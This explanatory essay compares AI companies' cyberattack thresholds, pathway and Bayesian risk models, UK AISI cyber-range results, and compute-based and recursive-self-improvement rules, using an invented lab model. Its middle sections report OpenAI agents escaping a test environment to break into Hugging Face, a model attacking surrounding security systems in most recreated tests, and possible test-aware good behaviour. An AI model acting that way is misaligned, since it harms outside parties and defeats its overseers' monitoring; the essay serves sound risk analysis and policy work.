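Company thresholds for cyberattack come closest to a working causal-route definition, because evaluators can safely test nearly every step of an attack. Such a definition needs a threat model (an account of who could cause what harm, and how), a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached that threshold, and a safeguard that the developer must add if it has.

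The thresholds use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. A hardened target is a system whose owners have closed the usual ways in.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. The risk must have a plausible "causal pathway" to severe harm, and tests must be able to track the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It must not have been possible with the tools available around 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

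Cyberattack meets all five, and OpenAI gives it two thresholds.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attackers launch today's kinds of attack in much greater numbers | A single attacker causes a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself |
| Ability | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
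| Safeguard | Tighter security, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The table does not include tests for these abilities. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework gave no details of how OpenAI would test for them, and that the company had not yet specified its safeguards for the Critical level. Both gaps mattered when a model reached that level in 2026.

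### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's wording with that of its two main competitors in July. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This threshold depends on the results of attacks, whereas OpenAI's depend on what a model can do.

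Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattack. In an earlier version of its policy, it described the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in the February 2026 version. Anthropic continued to test its models for cyber abilities, but had not committed to specific safeguards for specific results. Anterola and colleagues worked from the February text, but Anthropic put a revised policy into effect twelve days before their paper appeared.

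They think OpenAI's High threshold and Google's only threshold describe roughly the same harm, so the companies could agree on a common version. Neither competitor had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Other developers' thresholds vary even more. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected them from published frameworks. One of the most specific, from the start-up Magic, included an AI that would give a malicious person a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure, if that person had the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Meta started from outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and worked back to the abilities an attacker would need. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but set no threshold.

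### Multiplying through the stages

A pathway model breaks a harm into successive steps and estimates the chance of each. As an example with invented figures, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to disable a certain kind of factory, and each attempt has to get through four steps.

| Stage | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year if this chance alone rises by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the company's network | 0.5 | 0.8 |
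| Gain an administrator's powers | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Reach the machines' control system | 0.1 | 2 |
| Cause lasting damage before staff respond | 0.05 | 3.5 |

Without AI, the number of successful attacks a year is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5,

or one every two years. If AI raises the chance at the third stage from 0.1 to 0.8, the number rises to 4 a year. If AI instead makes the first stage certain to succeed, the number rises only to 1, because half of the attempts already got that far.

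A test score can mislead, as the last column shows. A benchmark that averages the four stages would rise by the same 7.5 percentage points in every row, but the last row would have more than four times as many successful attacks as the first. Improvement adds the most successful attacks at the stage where attackers now fail most often. A model could get top marks on the first three stages and still succeed in only 50 attacks a year, because 95 percent of attempts would fail at the last stage.

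The model also gives a measure of uplift, which is how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In the example with the improved third stage, an attacker's chance rises eightfold, from 0.05 percent to 0.4 percent, but the attacker still fails 249 times out of 250. Whether this increase is dangerous depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does.

An attacker may have more than one way to complete some stages of an attack. For example, they may enter a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a vulnerability, so the attack fails at that stage only if both methods fail. If the two methods work 30 percent and 20 percent of the time, independently of each other, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. A risk model that leaves out one of the methods will underestimate the risk.

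Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance of passing that stage *given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones*. Suppose an attack has two stages, and half of all companies are careless. Attackers pass each stage 90 percent of the time at careless companies and 10 percent of the time at careful ones. Measuring each stage separately across all companies would give a 50 percent chance at each, and so an estimated 25 percent chance of passing both. The true figure is 41 percent, because most attackers who pass the first stage are inside careless companies.

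Engineers call the general method probabilistic risk assessment. They developed much of it for nuclear power stations, where serious accidents happened too rarely to provide enough data, but pumps and valves failed often enough to do so. Researchers have far less data on the separate stages of AI-assisted attacks.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose translating every company's threshold into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack,

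expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage per success.

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. If each successful attack on a factory costs $10 million, AI that improves the third stage raises expected harm from $5 million to $40 million a year, an increase of $35 million. The increase would be larger if AI also led more people to attempt attacks.

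They then multiply by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for access limited to vetted users. It can be more than 1 for open weights (the model's parameters, published for anyone to download), because users can remove the safeguards. If vetted access cut the factor to 0.02, the model in the example would add only $0.7 million of harm a year. A threshold based on expected harm could therefore allow vetted access but not public access, while a threshold based on ability would apply equally to both.

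The proposal makes the assumptions behind a threshold visible, but the results depend heavily on them. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a model able to carry out whole attacks would need safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion of added harm under public access. Starting from $100 billion instead would allow exposure of 7.5 percent, and starting from the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which they consider far too low, would allow 45 percent.

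They call their other inputs, such as success rates and the effect of restricted access, illustrative estimates. A regulator therefore cannot yet use the figures to decide how strict the safeguards must be. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that public release without safeguards would exceed $1 billion across the whole confidence interval.

### A simpler trigger

Anterola and colleagues do not want a company's duties to depend on the dollar figure. They propose several triggers, the lowest of which is the first time a model completes a whole simulated attack. For this they chose The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) in which a model attacks a small corporate network in 32 steps.

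Results on the range show the difference between partial scores and a completed route. UK AISI found in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts. According to Anterola and colleagues, Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts in a later evaluation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten.

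The proposed rule applies when the statistical lower bound on a model's completion rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues intended this to stop a single lucky run from triggering the rule, but with the method they name, the lower bound is above zero whenever a model finishes even once. A model with a true success rate of 2 percent would trigger the rule in about 18 percent of ten-attempt tests. If the rule required three completions, such a model would almost never trigger it, but a model with a true rate of 20 percent would fail to trigger it about two times in three. A cautious regulator may prefer the rule as it stands, as long as everyone understands that one lucky run can trigger it.

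The rule also fixes the computing budget at 100 million tokens per attempt, because models get further when they can use more tokens. Models had already passed this trigger when the proposal appeared, so it is mainly useful for developers catching up. It would have given OpenAI a fair early warning of three to four months, since GPT-5.5 came out in April and OpenAI found in early August that it could not rule out the Critical level for a newer model.

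### Networks of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues recommend a more flexible kind of pathway model, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain, such as whether a model can find zero-days or how quickly companies install security updates. Arrows show what influences what, and a table for each point gives the chance of each possibility. New evidence updates every connected estimate according to the rules of probability.

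For example, suppose researchers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can take over hardened networks. They test it on a cyber range that a capable model would pass 90 percent of the time and a less capable one 10 percent of the time. If it passes, the chance that it is capable rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 percent.

Suppose they then discover that a mistake made the range easier, so that a less capable model would have passed half the time. The same calculation now gives only 31 percent. These figures are also invented, but they show how a network, unlike a bare score, can account for flaws in a test.

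The network can also include attackers and defenders. Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive message to get passwords or money. AI can make such messages more convincing, target them better and send more of them, but it can also help defenders catch them. The network can represent both effects, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Where data are missing, experts have to guess them, and a detailed diagram can make the guesses look better founded than they are.

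### August 2026 at OpenAI

OpenAI's top threshold, Critical, came into use on 7 August 2026. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

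A different unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models while staff strengthened the isolation of its research computers. New monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

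In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It used almost the same definition as in 2025 and judged its new safeguards good enough for release.

The threshold led OpenAI to delay training and release at considerable cost. But the framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company let some of Astra's training continue under the new controls. It had also left much of the preparation until it needed the safeguards. It announced that they were sufficient only 25 days after its first warning, and it set the standard, did the work and judged the result itself.

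The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. In separate trials with experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

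An outside assessment was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company that tests AI models, reports success rates on attacks against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Medium | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Hard | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are a reason to doubt that OpenAI's requirement of zero-days in "many" hardened systems was met. A model can also meet OpenAI's definition by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, and AISI's next test was directly relevant to that.

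### The Zero Energy range

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI planted a way into its earlier ranges but not into this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

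| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

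GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on this range, so its true success rate there is at least about 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. How well it would do against a real company is much less certain, for three reasons.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect what the public versions would do. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, and it also shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing them. It does not show how often an ordinary criminal could get the public version to help.

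The range also had no active defenders. Suppose a real attack took 20 steps that security staff might notice, and they had a 10 percent chance of catching the attacker at each. A model that always succeeded on an undefended network would then succeed about 12 percent of the time. At $168 an attempt, a criminal who attacked 1,000 such companies would still break into about 120 for $168,000. Defenders make the biggest difference when an attacker needs to enter one particular network.

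Finally, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Its effect on the results depends on which stage the extra access helped with. In the factory example, skipping the first stage would double the attacker's successes, and skipping the third would multiply them by ten. To measure the effect, AISI would have to correct the error and run the test again, because more runs with the same error would all have the same advantage.

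AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second part of the definition well, since the models attacked a hardened network from start to finish, without human help, by routes nobody had prepared for them. They provide less evidence for the first part, because one corporate network is not "many" critical systems. The results may fit Meta's 2025 threshold even better, since it covers the automated takeover, for much less than criminals would charge, of a corporate network that follows best practice.

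The result did not trigger any safeguards at OpenAI, which had already rated both models as Critical. It is mainly useful as outside evidence that the company's judgement was reasonable. It also shows how fast tests go out of date. Models first completed The Last Ones in April and solved its much harder successor in November, the first time AISI tested models on it.

### Whose aim it is

None of these thresholds requires an AI to have its own goals. Solver, which works only on problems people give it, would be dangerous enough to meet them if a person chose the victim and started the attack.

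Real cases already follow this pattern. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote the ransom notes. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. In both cases, people still chose the targets.

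Such cases make it harder to judge an attacker by skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of AI-assisted attacks with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Their findings cast doubt on the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. A pathway model built on older data may therefore underestimate the chances of success of unskilled people who can now get expert help.

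Safeguards against misuse work by making the AI refuse or by limiting who can use it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the harmful cyber requests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a criminal who made ten independent attempts would still have about a three in five chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore adds separate programs that look for abuse, and at first it limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. Such limits also affect people who protect networks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders, because attackers and defenders use many of the same abilities.

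The Hugging Face breach followed a different route. Agents taking a cyber test attacked another company's systems, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI now plans for both routes. When it later recreated the conditions of the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though it might have behaved better than usual if it recognised the test.

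The breach also shows the limits of a threshold based on ability. The model responsible was not Astra, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model as Critical. A less capable model caused damage because it had a way out of its test environment and did something nobody had asked for. Until then, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training and test run in which models used tools.

### Moving baselines and missing numbers

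A threshold based on uplift needs a baseline, and whether any model ever crosses the threshold can depend on which baseline is chosen. Amazon's threshold is based on the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of success with the tools of 2021, and four successive public models raise it to 11, 17, 23 and 29 percent. If the threshold is a gain of 10 points over what is already available, no model reaches it, because each adds only 6 points, even though together they add 24.

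The baseline is moving quickly. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in UK AISI's cyber evaluations, and the institute later found smaller gaps. OpenAI avoids this drift by using a fixed baseline, asking whether a harm was possible with the tools of 2021. But once criminals can download an equally good model, restricting a new one prevents little extra harm, yet a threshold based on a fixed baseline still applies in full. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company consider other developers' behaviour when it decides on safeguards, which brings back some of the drift.

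Companies also disagree about which routes to list. Meta included large-scale fraud among its cyber outcomes, but OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not mention it. A steady stream of small scams might never meet OpenAI's criteria, even if the total losses were enormous, because the harm is neither sudden nor impossible to remedy.

The largest omission is how much risk a company is willing to accept. OpenAI specifies how bad a severe harm is, but promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For an attack that would do $200 billion of damage, a one in 1,000 chance each year is an expected loss of $200 million a year, and a one in 20 chance is an expected loss of $10 billion. A company that accepted either risk could say it had sufficiently minimized it. Google DeepMind's "severe scale" is similarly open to interpretation.

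Outside reviewers have criticised the companies for this vagueness. Anterola and colleagues describe the thresholds as ad hoc, with little justification. Jackson and colleagues consider them only weakly connected to evidence and want numerical thresholds with stated uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. A company could publish such a number and the estimates behind it now. The number would often be wrong, but outsiders could compare it with the attacks that happened and ask the company to correct it.

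## Triggers in law and in proposed agreements

A company that writes its own threshold for cyberattack can also decide whether a model has reached it, and can change the wording later. A law has to cover companies that would rather avoid it, so legislators have looked for a condition that does not depend on a company's judgement. They have mostly chosen the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

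An imagined model, Lathe, shows what this choice misses. Lathe has 100 billion parameters and has had a lot of reinforcement learning on research tasks. Its developer has not released it but uses it inside the lab to pick and run most of the experiments. People set its goals each month and decide which results go into the next model. Since Lathe started this work, the lab's models have improved twice as fast as they did between 2022 and 2024. The lab earns $900 million a year from older models.

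### Counting operations

Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Lathe's developer used 14 trillion tokens, so pretraining took

6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion = 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

During reinforcement learning, Lathe generated 1.5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, which adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the lowest legal threshold of 10²⁵.

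A developer knows roughly what this total will be before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. An inspector can check it. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed, they need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The company's purchase records, electricity bills and job logs should be consistent with that. A model cannot lower the count by doing badly on tests on purpose, and a small company can easily work out that it is exempt.

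However, the operation count becomes a worse guide to ability every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer needs only a 27th as many operations after three years for the same performance. Lathe could then match a model that took 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations three years earlier, which is well above every threshold in current law. Reinforcement learning makes the count even less reliable, because it took only an eighth of Lathe's operations but may account for most of its skill at running experiments.

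### Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

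The total includes operations used to generate synthetic training data. If the lab had spent another 0.5 × 10²⁴ operations having an older model write training text for Lathe, Lathe would exceed the threshold. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research and development before putting them on the market. As long as Lathe stays inside the lab, the rules may not cover it, however much computing power went into it. This is a serious gap if the danger comes from AI research, which happens inside the lab.

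The Act's requirements for the models it covers go beyond a count of operations. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories write scenarios of how a model could cause harm, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with risk tiers they defined in advance. They must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the features they should consider. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must find another way to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

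California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning and other later changes. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They have to manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

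- by giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This is a causal-route definition, but it doesn't trigger a stop. A large developer must publish and follow its own framework for managing these risks, including the thresholds it uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the group. The list of routes doesn't include faster AI research, although it could lead to any of them.

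New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing operations and revenue. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

Lathe is below the compute threshold in all three places. Its developer's revenue meets the thresholds in California and New York, but the model would need about ten times as many training operations to be covered there.

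### Spending, revenue and performance

New York's legislators originally wanted to cover developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The amended law uses revenue instead. Each possible measure leaves out a different kind of developer or model.

| Measure | When an official can know it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Before training | Efficient models, and models that improve through better tools |
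| Spending on training | Before or during training | Developers with cheap chips |
| Company revenue | After the financial year | Companies with rich investors and no products |
| Performance | After tests | Models that developers test badly or that hide their abilities |

A spending threshold becomes less strict over time. If computing power per dollar grows by half each year, $100 million buys 3.4 times as many operations after three years, and developers need fewer operations as algorithms improve. A revenue threshold spares universities and small companies the paperwork, but revenue has little to do with what a model can do. Requiring developers to meet two thresholds narrows a law further. A company with no revenue could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and avoid most of California's duties.

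*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines "frontier" AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. This definition would cover Lathe if reinforcement learning had made it good enough, and the threshold never has to be rewritten with a new number. However, the threshold rises whenever the leading companies improve. If the best score on an index rises by 15 points a year, so does the minimum score for a frontier model, and a model can fall out of the group without becoming any less dangerous.

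### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky's 2024 proposal starts with the harm. A tripwire is an ability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and so should trigger strong, possibly costly safeguards. Karnofsky gives five criteria for a good one:

- A plausible account connects the ability to harm.
- Keeping the risk low could require difficult safeguards. If the safeguards are cheap and quick, companies should simply add them as soon as the risk seems plausible.
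- Without safeguards, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval (the hardest practical test).
- The ability might arrive fairly soon.

In principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful AI. If they cost $3 billion and the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, they have to lower its probability by more than three percentage points. Karnofsky left out fraud because early cases might lead banks to improve their defences before the damage became large enough.

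He proposed six tripwires. In the table, the second column gives the most demanding practical test or measure for each.

| Ability | What an inspector would look at | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert to a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempting harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | Widely adopted. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out similar abilities |
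| Raise several states' weapons programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempting harmless versions of the hardest tasks | OpenAI has a related threshold for new biological threats |
| Raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of top intelligence services | Typical state hackers using AI to attack organisations that have agreed to it | OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical cyber level. Anthropic dropped its cyber category |
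| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable new vulnerabilities | How much faster vulnerability researchers work with AI | Partly covered by the same OpenAI level |
| Make professional persuasion much cheaper | Trials measuring votes or views changed per dollar | OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Whether AI can do the research teams' work at similar cost, and the pace of progress compared with 2022–2024 | Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met a similar threshold |

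The company thresholds differ from Karnofsky's, so OpenAI's finding about Astra does not prove that either of his cyber tripwires has been crossed. His hacking tripwire requires a comparison between state programmes, whereas the Critical level can apply to a model working alone. Evidence about vulnerabilities is also easy to misread. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems in the autumn of 2026, and Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter article *AI* that the company's models did much of the finding. An inspector would still need to know how many of these issues an attacker could have exploited and how many the staff would have found without the models.

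The AI research tripwire would apply to Lathe if a doubling counts as a dramatic acceleration. Karnofsky's baseline helps because it is fixed at 2022 to 2024. A company that instead compared each year with the last could double its pace, stay at that pace and report no further acceleration.

Karnofsky calls the proposal a sketch and says that further analysis may undermine the case for any of the six tripwires. He thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others, and he found the harm from persuasion hard to quantify. He considers only what an AI can do through a computer, as a remote worker would. He does not cover enforcement, transparency or accountability. He specifies what to test for but not who has to run a test that may need months of work and dozens of volunteers.

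### Routine AI development or recursion

AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for example to filter training data, so a law banning this would stop ordinary engineering. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursion and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that is writing guidance on the subject with developers. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

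Many definitions require full automation. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI research that needs no human intervention. It notes that AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Lathe's lab works the same way, so it would not meet this definition even if people there spent only an hour a month making decisions.

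Measures of AI's share of the work also do not show whether the loop is closed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI led about 26 percent of its research and development work and collaborated on 90 percent, according to *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026). AI could lead half of the projects without closing the loop if people choose every project. But the loop could be nearly closed even if AI leads only a tenth of the work, provided that tenth includes choosing the projects and approving the next model.

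An inspector would learn more from the way a lab has set up its research. Four questions seem especially useful.

| Question | Where to look | Lathe |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next experiment? | Job logs and instructions to the model | Mostly Lathe |
| Can the AI change its successor's training data, rewards or code? | Access permissions | Only in experiments |
| Who decides which changes go into the next model? | Approval records and interviews with staff | People |
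| Who checks the results? | Test records | Partly Lathe |

A lab where AI does all four is much closer to recursion than one where AI only runs experiments that people have designed. Answering the third question requires interviews as well as records, because a person can approve a change without understanding it. A regulator could require stronger safeguards once AI both chooses the experiments and checks the results, because mistakes can then build up before anyone notices. Under that rule, Lathe would already be close to requiring stronger safeguards, although its training compute is below all the thresholds.

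### Amodei's speed limit

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should also slow down, because AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

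In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible US law. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Parekh describes a further element, thresholds of ability that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety and security. The rules on internal use would cover Lathe if its developer counted as a frontier company.

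The newest part is a waiting period to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, and an agency could lengthen the period.

To enforce this, an inspector would need to know when training ended, how much better the model was than its predecessor, and what staff used it for during the wait. Job logs could show the last of these, but the other two leave room for evasion. A developer could release ten small upgrades and argue that none was significantly more capable than the one before. Inspectors could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed its waiting period. A developer could also start using an unfinished version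 before training officially ended, or have the new model write training data for the next one and call this safety work.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would delay a loss of control by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop without waiting for its competitors.

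Even 84 days overstates the delay, because the older model keeps working during the waits. If it does research at 80 percent of the new model's speed, each 14-day wait loses 2.8 days of progress, and six waits lose about 17 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a more detailed model of AI progress and got a similar figure, estimating that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, on the generous assumption that they began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. He calls these estimates very uncertain.

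One advantage of a fixed wait over a fixed count of operations is that it becomes stricter as development speeds up. A 14-day wait is about 8 percent of the cycle if a new generation arrives every 180 days, and half if one arrives every 28 days. By contrast, Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks has little effect on the pace of research, because other research continues. In Lifland's model, the decision delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which could make it worthwhile anyway.

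Lifland supports the waiting period but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold. He thinks disputes over whether a model is too risky are unavoidable, given the state of the science. A cap would again give regulators a quantity they can count. It would also restrict the work Lathe does, which a limit on training operations does not cover.

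### Lathe under every rule

| Rule | What decides | Does it apply to Lathe? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Not automatically, and perhaps not at all while Lathe stays in the lab |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ training operations | No |
| Limit on prediction loss | Loss after pretraining | Probably not, if its skill comes from reinforcement learning |
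| Karnofsky's weapons, cyber and persuasion tripwires | Trials of each ability | Unknown until someone runs them |
| Karnofsky's AI research tripwire | Automated research or dramatically faster progress | Probably |
| Full recursion | No human intervention | No |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable frontier model improving later ones | Yes, until the wait ends |
| Cap on research computing | The lab's total use for AI research | Depends on the cap |

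Under the rules already in law, Lathe clearly creates no duties for its developer. The rules more likely to apply use terms such as "dramatic" and "significantly", which leave the developer unsure of its duties. A company that cannot tell whether it is breaking the law may abandon useful work or spend its money on lawyers. But an agency can make vague terms more precise. For example, it could define "significantly more capable" as a rise of five points on a named index, with an independent laboratory doing the testing.

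### Verification between rivals

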